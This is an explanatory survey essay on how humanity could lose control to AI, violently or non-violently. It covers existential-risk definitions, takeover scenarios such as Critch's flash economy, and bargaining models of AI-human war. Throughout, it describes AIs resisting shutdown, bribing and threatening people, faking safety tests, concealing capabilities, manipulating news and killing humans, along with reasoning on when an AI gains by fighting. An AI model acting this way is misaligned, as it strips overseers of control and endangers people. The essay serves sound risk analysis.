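# Violent and non-violent loss of control to AI

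## Control, loss of control and existential catastrophe

Loss of control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the AI systems that shape their future. People could lose control in two broad ways. In the violent case, AI systems kill, injure or threaten people until resistance fails. In the non-violent case, people adopt AI, trade with it, follow its advice and come to depend on it, until they no longer make the choices that shape the world. Neither has happened. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, and follows it through the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

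### AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. AI passed human experts in some single fields years ago. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) gives the examples of various games and protein structure prediction. Generality matters as well as skill, partly because a general system can work on AI itself. Bales describes two loops that could speed up progress: AI tools help engineers build better AI tools, and profits from AI pay for research that brings in more profit. Diminishing returns could stall both loops.

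A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers, or people in general, want. It need not wish anyone harm. Kasirzadeh retells a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in which an advanced AI, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers), takes over Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The example illustrates two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help achieve very different final goals.

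Bales sets out the argument for danger without endorsing it. Some AI systems will pursue goals, because developers find such systems useful or because training happens to produce them. These systems will tend to seek money, computing power and energy, which help with nearly any goal. They may succeed, because they will be numerous and already at work inside armies and economies. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that their goals are compatible with human flourishing.

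Each step is open to dispute. Bales himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take the existential threat from AI seriously, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has called it "preposterously ridiculous".

If AIs with goals that people would reject came to make the most consequential decisions, the outcome would be a takeover, whether the AIs seized power or people handed over the decisions one at a time, since the same AIs would end up in charge. Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power.

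### What makes a catastrophe existential

The usual standard for the worst outcomes comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which classifies risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples them. Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to one person include permanent severe brain injury and life imprisonment, as well as death. For a whole people, they include permanent enslavement as well as genocide. An existential risk is a terminal risk to all of humankind, whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

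Mass killing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from them. He listed a repressive world government that never fell as an existential risk.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) used a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why permanence matters so much. Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was far greater, because killing the last one per cent also prevents every later generation from existing. Bostrom roughly estimated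 that at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could still be to come if Earth can support a billion people at a time and stays habitable for another billion years. The about eight billion people alive today amount to less than a millionth of that number.

The sum depends on the assumptions that a future life counts as much as a present one and that the values of lives can be added together. Anyone who rejects those assumptions will put more weight on the deaths, and therefore on whether a loss of control is violent. Bostrom argued that other moral views also give reasons to avoid an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, treats the future of humanity as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and which includes science, the arts and the search for a more just society.

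Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition: an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord divided such catastrophes into three types by what remains afterwards: extinction, which leaves no humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves no civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but stuck in "a terrible form, with little or no value". A new dark age does not count if people eventually recover from it. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them: none, some, or most or all. A population can therefore be content even though it has lost nearly all of its potential.

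Gradual catastrophes were part of the concept from the start. Bostrom's 2002 paper had four categories, and all but the first turn on "posthumanity", a far more capable successor to present-day humanity:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design.
- **Crunches:** human life continues in some form, but never develops into posthumanity.
- **Shrieks:** posthumanity arrives, but in a form that covers only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
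- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or nearly so.

The distinction between a "bang" and a "whimper" is separate from the distinction between violent and peaceful catastrophes. Bostrom's two main examples of a whimper are a slow conquest by hostile aliens and evolutionary competition that wears away human values without any attacker. He classes badly programmed superintelligence as a bang if it wipes people out and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out faulty goals. He also warned that the evolutionary whimper might take a long time to play out, but near-term choices could determine whether it happens. The only feasible way to avoid it may be never to start on that course.

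By 2013 Bostrom had replaced these categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Only extinction requires that intelligent life die out, but Bostrom judged the other three comparably serious. Flawed realization bears most directly on AI. In this scenario, civilisation reaches the height of its technology, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", for instance because machines without consciousness have replaced people and nobody is left to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom acknowledged that calling a future dismal takes a value judgement, so people can dispute whether many non-violent outcomes are existential catastrophes. Extinction is easier to classify because it is a matter of fact.

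Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in sum. Kasirzadeh thinks AI could instead cause many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. The choice matters if humanity has lost control but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of regaining it, because its potential in a sense remains even though the expected value of its future has shrunk to almost nothing.

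### What counts as losing control

Official definitions of loss of control are newer and agree less. The European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, defines the risk broadly as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The definition in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, is narrower. It requires that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition again describes AI systems operating outside anyone's control, and links the danger to systems that can evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report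 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the Code with the 2025 Safety Report and found that the two cover different events. They mention a coding system that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This incident fits the Code's wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not the Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple.

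One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees instead of setting a single threshold. It ranks events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

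To see where the literature falls on this range, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The rest include engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure. The review uses economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and scores a loss of D dollars on a logarithmic scale as 100 × log(D) / log(550 trillion). Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion, the highest loss threshold that US agencies have used to define a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. A loss of that size scores 62 out of 100.

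The method suits disasters better than slow change. Both scores come from one dollar figure, so every case lies on a single diagonal, and the graph cannot show a loss that is mild at first but permanent. An economy in which AI does all the work and makes all the decisions might show no damage in dollars, and might even boom. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. Yet their upper boundary is existential catastrophe, which they describe, without mentioning deaths, as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which has its own graded scale, covers slow change more fully. It predicts that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once, as AI models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions.

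### Whose control is lost

Most people have almost no say in where civilisation is going, although talk of humanity losing control suggests that humanity has control now. Bales points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society differs from the loss of democratic control. A small group might also use AI to seize power over everyone else. Nearly all of humanity would then have lost control, but some humans would still have it, and Bales treats that case separately from AI takeover.

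Bales also distinguishes three ways people could lose power to AI. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, including the ability to get food and shelter, form social ties and find meaning in what they do. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Human influence here includes both a worldwide democratic process and the whims of one tyrant.

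A person can suffer one of these without the others. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems hold the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation across it. Nobody goes hungry or takes orders from a machine, but humanity has no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. In a mixed society where the AIs had moral status and outnumbered humans, their larger share of influence might even be just, though it would not follow that people ought to create such AIs.

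The definitions of existential catastrophe use "humanity" to mean more than the human species. Bostrom means all Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord includes any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to, in a passage reproduced in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. AIs could therefore run the future without destroying humanity's potential in this wide sense, if they were the right kind of beings and did well with it. Loss of control and existential catastrophe can also each happen without the other. An asteroid could cause the catastrophe, and people could lose control to AIs that made the future a good one. The worry is about cases in which people lose control, cannot get it back, and the future that follows is far less valuable than it could have been.

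That description does not include force. Killing is terrible in its own right, but Bostrom and Ord measure an existential catastrophe by its effect on the future. How much to fear an outcome also depends on how likely it is and how hard it is to stop, and violence could affect each of these differently. Does the use of force change how much people should fear losing control to AI?

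## How violent and non-violent scenarios differ

An AI takeover can be violent, fast, intended by the AI, or carried out by a single AI, and any of these features can occur without the others. People often imagine all four together when they hear "AI takeover", picturing one machine that turns against people and defeats them within days. Someone who fears a takeover because it would be fast, or because a hostile AI would plan it, may mistake violence for the source of the danger.

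Published classifications often group separate features of a scenario together. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden loss of control as the work of a single very capable AI, and gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many systems interacting. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts "an overt and quick takeover" with a slow build-up of threats and weaknesses. Quick non-violent takeovers and slow violent ones don't clearly fit either classification.

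### Force, speed, intent and number

A scenario is violent if people lose control because of killing, injury or threats. Otherwise it is non-violent, or quiet, even if people die years later as a result of losing control.

Speed can refer to how fast AI improves, how fast people lose control, or how fast the harm arrives, and these can differ widely. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour. The switch to automated trading behind the crash had taken years.

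Researchers also disagree about what counts as "fast." *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow. It argues that an AI could cause a catastrophe quickly if it gained access to a dangerous system that already exists, or if every step was digital. A plan that depends on new physical inventions would be slow even for a very intelligent AI, because the AI would have to test them in the real world.

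Intent is harder to determine, because an AI can cause outcomes it did not aim for. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the International AI Safety Report distinguishes active from passive loss of control. It is active when AI systems evade or oppose human oversight, and passive when people hand over important decisions because they trust the AI or because competitors are doing the same. An AI could oppose oversight without hurting anyone, for example by faking the results of a safety test.

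People could also die without any AI intending to kill them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which all or almost all humans die according to whether anyone meant to kill them. It divides the intentional scenarios by whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI had the intention. In the unintentional ones, the deaths are a side effect of industrial progress. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human influence that requires no sudden leap in AI and no openly hostile system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones, such as a rogue AI, because they call for different containment measures.

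*Paths to failure* (O'Connell, von Wendt and colleagues, 2023) counts a group of systems as one AI if they all pursue the same overall goal, so a million robots could count as one AI and two rival programs as two. A single AI could take over without force. In what the paper calls "takeover from within", the leaders of a company or state rely on their AI more and more, until they are figureheads who do what it tells them.

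Scenarios with many AIs can also be violent. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines a "flash war" between two countries whose detection systems automatically respond to any attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone, even though no AI in the story seeks power.

The number of AIs involved can also change during a scenario. O'Connell and colleagues expect one AI to dominate in the end, because an AI that can keep improving itself has nothing to gain from weaker partners. Critch finds it more plausible that several AIs would trade with or fight one another.

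### Combining force and speed

The table below sorts scenarios only by force and speed. The line between fast and slow is about two years, which is still little time to pass new laws or negotiate a treaty.

| | Fast (up to about two years) | Slow (several years or decades) |
|---|---|---|
| **Violent** | A superintelligent AI kills people with bioweapons and drones (Chin) | People who accept AI rule fight a world war against people who reject it (Critch and Tsimerman) |
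| **Quiet** | The "flash economy": AI-run organisations make people rich and dependent (Critch) | Gradual disempowerment: AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government (Kulveit and colleagues) |

Chin takes the bioweapons scenario from a work of fiction and concedes that its details may look unrealistic. Chin notes that people who warn of a sudden takeover rarely describe the physical steps. They argue that once a misaligned superintelligence exists, catastrophe is likely whatever method it chooses.

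The world war scenario in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy begins with an AI that makes content for a social media company and wants to avoid being shut off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a copy of an AGI. The two systems then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Fewer than half of all people accept them as a government, and a global war follows in which a large part of humanity dies. The AIs' side wins, and the survivors lead pleasant lives until the AIs have built an economy that no longer needs people. The AIs then kill them. Critch and Tsimerman do not say how long the war lasts. The scenario belongs in the slow column if the war takes about as long as the two world wars, which lasted four and six years.

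Other scenarios are harder to classify as violent or non-violent because the people who proposed them focused mostly on other features. By 2021, researchers had proposed seven prominent takeover scenarios. These can be told apart without considering the use of force, by whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one AI or many take over, and how the AIs' goals went wrong.

Two of the seven scenarios, the classic "brain in a box" and the flash economy, are fast. In "brain in a box", one AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. In the other five scenarios, AI improves step by step while people use it throughout society. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote three of these and Critch wrote one. In the fifth, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one AI buys more computing power than its competitors and improves itself until it can defeat all opposition.

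How an AI's goals go wrong is a better clue to violence than speed is. In outer misalignment, developers train an AI towards the wrong target, such as a low number of reported crimes instead of a low number of crimes. In inner misalignment, the AI ends up with a goal that differs from its training target. An AI that wants the world to look good to people has a reason to avoid visible bloodshed that an AI with an unrelated goal lacks. This is only a tendency, because an AI that cares about good readings might find it easiest to seize the cameras and sensors that produce them, and then fight anyone who tried to take them back.

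### The flash economy

Critch's flash economy scenario shows how quickly people could lose control with almost no force. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin and encourages people to use it by giving away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses that run themselves through computer code. The DAOs search the web for profitable deals, arrange them by email and take a cut. Each DAO's goal is roughly to maximise production and trade in its own industry.

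There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. They find that better bargaining methods earn them more GasCoin, so they buy computing power and start their own AI research. By day 90, many can predict human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. Some run anonymous news sites that publish true information about companies, chosen to make each company want a deal. By day 150, the DAOs do business with almost every major company. Within the first six months, they also begin building mines and well-defended factories.

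In the second half of the year, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of many large property companies. It hires about 100,000 carpenters to work with its robots and gives away 10,000 new houses a day. As robots replace the carpenters, who receive generous severance pay, the rate rises to 100,000 a day. Robotic farms provide free food. House prices fall, so many homeowners get free cars, yachts or new houses to keep them from demanding regulation. Nearly everyone reads news that the DAOs have selected to make themselves look good, and some religious leaders call the new wealth a miracle. A few officials worry, but governments react more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the DAOs seem to be doing so much good.

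At the start of the second year, a DAO negotiates the abolition of nuclear weapons with every country that has them. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. With unlimited materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. To avoid a war, the DAOs divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. People realise that the DAOs' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the factories and cannot get past their defences. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

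In the flash economy story, people lose control almost entirely through trade, gifts and favourable news. The only threat comes during the nuclear negotiations, when armed drones visit some of the leaders "to encourage their compliance". The plot does not need the drones, since the leaders might have accepted such a popular deal anyway. But the threat comes at an important moment, because nuclear weapons were perhaps the last means people had of destroying the factories.

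Critch takes no position on how fast such events could really happen. The timetable depends on very rapid construction, and delays seem most likely in physical work. A longer timetable would bring the story close to Critch's own slower version, in which ordinary companies automate over years. The story would still be quiet, but people would have more time to notice the danger and act.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

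Kasirzadeh sorts AI catastrophes by how they develop. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions add up until a trigger sets off an irreversible collapse.

The usual example of a decisive catastrophe is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and its influence spreads through the economy until nothing can stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, different AI systems damage different parts of society, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile.

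Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

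The accumulative path builds slowly but can end very violently. It may also leave no human or machine in charge, in which case AI would have caused the catastrophe without taking over. The decisive hypothesis requires a sudden, immense event, but that event need not be an attack. A superintelligence that bought the world's factories and persuaded governments to let it run them would fit the hypothesis as well as one that released a plague.

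Gradual disempowerment differs from both because it can become complete without a collapse. Institutions can keep working, and even work better, while they gradually stop serving people. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) groups Kasirzadeh's scenario with that of Kulveit and colleagues as "gradual", but describes the first as ending in the collapse of society and the second as a "systemic drift". Chin combines the two more fully, defining gradual loss of control as Kasirzadeh does, with a critical event that sets off the catastrophe, but then giving an example from the literature on gradual disempowerment. In that example, AI takes people's jobs until they cannot afford to live, and no critical event occurs.

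The difference affects which preventive measures would work. Better-protected power grids might have interrupted the chain of events in Kasirzadeh's story, but they would not help people whose work and votes no longer mattered.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential. Jedlička objects that both gradual scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with little organised opposition. If people did resist, a non-violent scenario could become violent.

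### What counts as violence

Some cases are hard to classify even when speed, intent and number are set aside. Suppose an AI releases an engineered virus, and most people die before anyone knows where it came from. This path is violent because the killing ends human control, even though no battle takes place and the AI makes no demands.

If the virus instead escaped by accident from a laboratory that AI systems ran, and AI systems then took charge of what was left, people would again lose control because of the deaths. That path is violent by the definition used here, though many people would hesitate to call an accident violent. Critch and Tsimerman avoid part of this problem by borrowing a rule from homicide law. If someone sets out to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies, the extinction counts as intentional. In one of their scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases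 a deadly pathogen, planning to bargain with its private vaccine. The bargaining fails, and most humans die.

A bloodless coup is violent because it relies on the threat of force, not because it is illegal. Suppose AI systems in command of an army's drones use them to surround a capital, and the government surrenders without a shot being fired. It surrenders because the drones could fire.

Some writers treat illegality as enough to make a takeover violent. Matthew Barnett, who favours giving AIs legal rights, wrote in a comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that taking over violently means acquiring power "unlawfully or destructively". An AI that secretly altered an election result would then count as violent, even if it threatened no one. It seems clearer to call this fraud, and to judge force and legality separately. *Capability-Based Planning for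 AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a similar distinction, classifying cases of power concentration by whether anyone intended the outcome and, separately, by whether they had the authority to act as they did.

Violence may also continue after a coup. Chin compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean military's coup of 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. During the 17 years of dictatorship that followed, the regime reportedly killed thousands of people and tortured tens of thousands. Even an AI that gained power without violence might need violence to keep it.

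In the hardest case to classify, AIs lawfully buy up farmland, because solar panels earn more there than crops do, until people starve. Critch and Tsimerman tell a similar story in which robots gain legal rights, take over almost all paid work and come to outnumber human voters. Farming then becomes less profitable than infrastructure for machines, and within a few years most of the remaining humans die of hunger or other side effects. They had already lost their economic and political power when the food ran out. This path to loss of control is therefore non-violent, since the starvation was a result of losing control rather than the cause.

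A non-violent scenario may not be peaceful in every sense. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025) uses "peaceful disempowerment" for a change in which people lose most of their share of wealth and power but continue to live alongside AIs without any major catastrophe. Mass starvation would not qualify, even if it resulted from lawful purchases.

The order of events could also affect whether a scenario counts as violent. If AIs bought the land while people could still resist, and hunger forced people to give in, the purchases would work like a siege. Property rights also depend on force, because guards have to use or threaten it to keep hungry people off the land. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, some people turn to violent protest, and the machines kill them. How much of this a scenario can contain and still count as non-violent is a matter of judgement.

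Loss of control through persuasion can be non-violent even when the persuasion is deceptive. For example, AIs might invent an ideology so compelling that people willingly go hungry to support a growing robot economy. If the AIs know the ideology is false, their deception may make the believers' consent worthless, but the scenario is still non-violent because no one attacks or threatens the believers. The case is less clear if believers' children, who never accepted the ideology, also go hungry, or if believers force their neighbours to join in.

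A threat never carried out still counts as violence if it is the reason people give up control. Cases where people fear violence that nobody has threatened are harder to classify. In one version of Critch's slower story, some people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies. The companies have not threatened anyone, but the governments find no way to shut them down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they do nothing. If the prospect of war counts as a threat, many otherwise non-violent scenarios become violent near the end, because AIs that run most of an economy will usually be able to defend it. Counting only threats that someone actually makes keeps the two categories distinct, but it classifies some scenarios as non-violent even though fear of violence holds people back.

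## When AIs and humans would fight

War destroys things that both sides want. If both sides could foresee how a war would end, they would do better to divide what they want in line with that result, without fighting. Most conflicts do end without violence. Conflicting goals are therefore not enough to explain a war between AIs and humans; something must also stop them from making a deal.

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon set out the main ways rational leaders could end up at war even when a peaceful settlement would leave both sides better off. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to AGIs that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate what their opponents will do, and have roughly human-level power. These AIs could fight without a state of their own, as a single system, a swarm of copies, or a large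 AI-run corporation, and the war might start as a guerrilla campaign in a country with weak institutions. Goldstein argues that the conditions that usually keep rivals at peace could easily be missing between AIs and humans.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a stock of resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share d of the resources and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability p. A's expected payoff from war is p(1 − d), and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so the two sides together lose d by fighting.

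A will accept any peaceful share x that is at least as large as what it expects from war. B gets the remainder, 1 − x, and applies the same test:

- A accepts if x ≥ p(1 − d).
- B accepts if 1 − x ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d), which means that x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

The shares between those two limits are the bargaining range. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, so A will accept no less than 0.4 and B will let A have no more than 0.6. Goldstein loosely gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what B expects from war. The most that B would let A have is 1 minus that amount.

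The range is always d wide, so a change in the odds moves it up or down without narrowing it. If A is an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, which leaves humanity with between 8 and 28 per cent. A peaceful deal can be very unequal, since it only has to be better for each side than fighting.

Some preferences would shrink the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, describes spiteful AIs, which count an enemy's losses as gains, and risk-seeking AIs, which might prefer gambling for everything to accepting a guaranteed half. Training could produce spite by accident if it rewarded agents for beating others, because hurting a rival would earn as much reward as doing better oneself. Clifton considers it unlikely that an AI would lose nothing by fighting. For most AIs, therefore, some deal would be better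 than war, provided that both sides agreed on the odds of winning and kept their promises.

### Disagreement about the odds

Let a be the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning, and let h be humanity's estimate of the AI's chance. The AI insists on at least a(1 − d). Humanity will give up at most 1 − (1 − h)(1 − d), which equals d + h(1 − d). No deal is possible if the AI's minimum is above humanity's maximum, which happens when:

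a − h > d / (1 − d)

If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), a deal is possible as long as the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is no more than 25 percentage points above people's estimate. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 70 per cent chance and people think it has 40 per cent. The AI demands at least 0.56 of what is at stake, people offer at most 0.52, and they fight. If the AI had put its chance at 60 per cent, it would have accepted 0.48, and a deal would have been possible.

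Disagreement about the odds can prevent a deal only when the sides are too optimistic about their own chances. If each side overrates the other, the range of deals both would accept gets wider. The more destructive they expect a war to be, the more they can disagree about the odds without fighting. Once d reaches 0.5, the permitted gap is 1, the largest possible, so no disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal. Information failures are therefore most likely to cause a war that at least one side expects to do fairly little damage.

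Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict. Nobody can work out an AI's chance of military victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI. Even the engineers who train AI systems know little about how the systems will pursue their goals.

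However, people can agree on the odds of something that is hard to predict, as they do with a coin toss. Goldstein also argues that AIs and people may analyse evidence differently, that both have reason to bluff, and that many people will refuse to believe an AI could beat them. Leaders who were certain of victory would set h at zero and offer the AI no more than 0.2. The AI would then do better to fight if it thought its chance of winning was above 25 per cent.

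States that use AI face a similar problem with each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A country could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its defences. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, which at least have long experience of each other.

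AIs might also hide their strength. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people who would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. In the model, if such AIs are not too common and lose little enough by hiding, every highly capable AI conceals its ability, whether or not it shares human goals. People would then underrate the AI, which makes h too low. The AI could correct the mistake by revealing its strength and asking for a better deal, but people might then stop it at once.

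### Power shifts

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose AIs and humans divide a stock worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round settles both rounds and destroys a fifth of everything. Humanity has a 0.9 chance of winning in the first round but only a 0.1 chance in the second.

- **War now:** humanity can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44.
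- **Peace now:** humanity gets at most the whole of the first round, worth 1. In the second round the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so it leaves humanity at most 0.28. The total is 1.28.

Humanity does better by attacking, even though war wastes 0.4 of the 2 available. The AI would give up much of the stock to prevent this. If it could bind itself to leave humanity three-quarters of the stock in both rounds, humanity would get 1.5 and the AI would get 0.5, which is more than the 0.16 it can expect from an early war. But in the second round, the AI would get 0.72 by fighting and only 0.25 by keeping its promise. Humanity can foresee this, so it would not believe the promise.

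In this example, humanity attacks only if its chance of winning starts high and then falls far. If it expected its chance to stay above 0.3, peace would be worth more than the 1.44 it could get from war, and it would not attack. If its chance in the first round were below 0.8, war would be worth less than the 1.28 it could get from peace. With a longer future, humanity might attack from a weaker starting position. If there are seven rounds, and its chance is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the other six, war is worth 2.8 and the best peace 2.68. People who thought the whole future was at stake might therefore attack on much worse odds than people who cared only about the next few years.

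States have sometimes attacked rivals to stop them from gaining power. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, and some scholars argue that Germany went to war in 1914 to prevent Russia from growing stronger. A rising power that expects such an attack may strike first. Goldstein notes that sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones, because rivals may be able to adjust to a gradual shift through repeated bargaining. AI could produce sudden shifts because new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow, and because AI systems can help build better ones.

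Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. In 1967, whoever held the Golan Heights would have a military advantage in the next war, so neither Israel nor Syria could safely give them up. Similarly, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and people would be weaker if they let an AI improve itself a little. Compromise doesn't help much, because even a partial concession changes each side's chances of winning later disputes.

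AIs might be better than people at making promises that others can trust. Clifton suggests that they could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. The forum post *freeing thucydides* imagines rival powers handing their weapons to an AI that enforces the agreement between them. States have never had such an enforcer, which the post presents as a main reason wars happen.

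These ideas fit conflicts between AIs, or between states that trust their AIs, better than conflicts between AIs and people. Humans can't let others inspect their minds, and they would need to trust the AI that enforced the treaty, when whether they can trust it is in doubt. Timing is also a problem. Clifton warns that AIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build trustworthy successors. According to Mohseni, a device that binds AIs is most likely to work if people build it while they still have leverage, because its terms will reflect which side was stronger when they were agreed.

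### From limited to total war

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, mainly explains how a war might get worse, rather than why it would begin. Countries at war often limit the fighting by sparing cities, staying out of a neighbouring country or not using poison gas, partly because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein represents this choice as a stag hunt, a game in which all players do best if they all cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. Each cell gives humanity's payoff and then the AI's.

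| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Humanity fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Humanity does best to hold back if the AI holds back, for a payoff of 0.4 instead of 0.3, and to fight without limits if the AI does, for 0.1 instead of 0. If q is the chance that the AI holds back, then holding back is worth 0.4q to humanity and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q). These are equal when q is 0.5. With these payoffs, each side will limit the war only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

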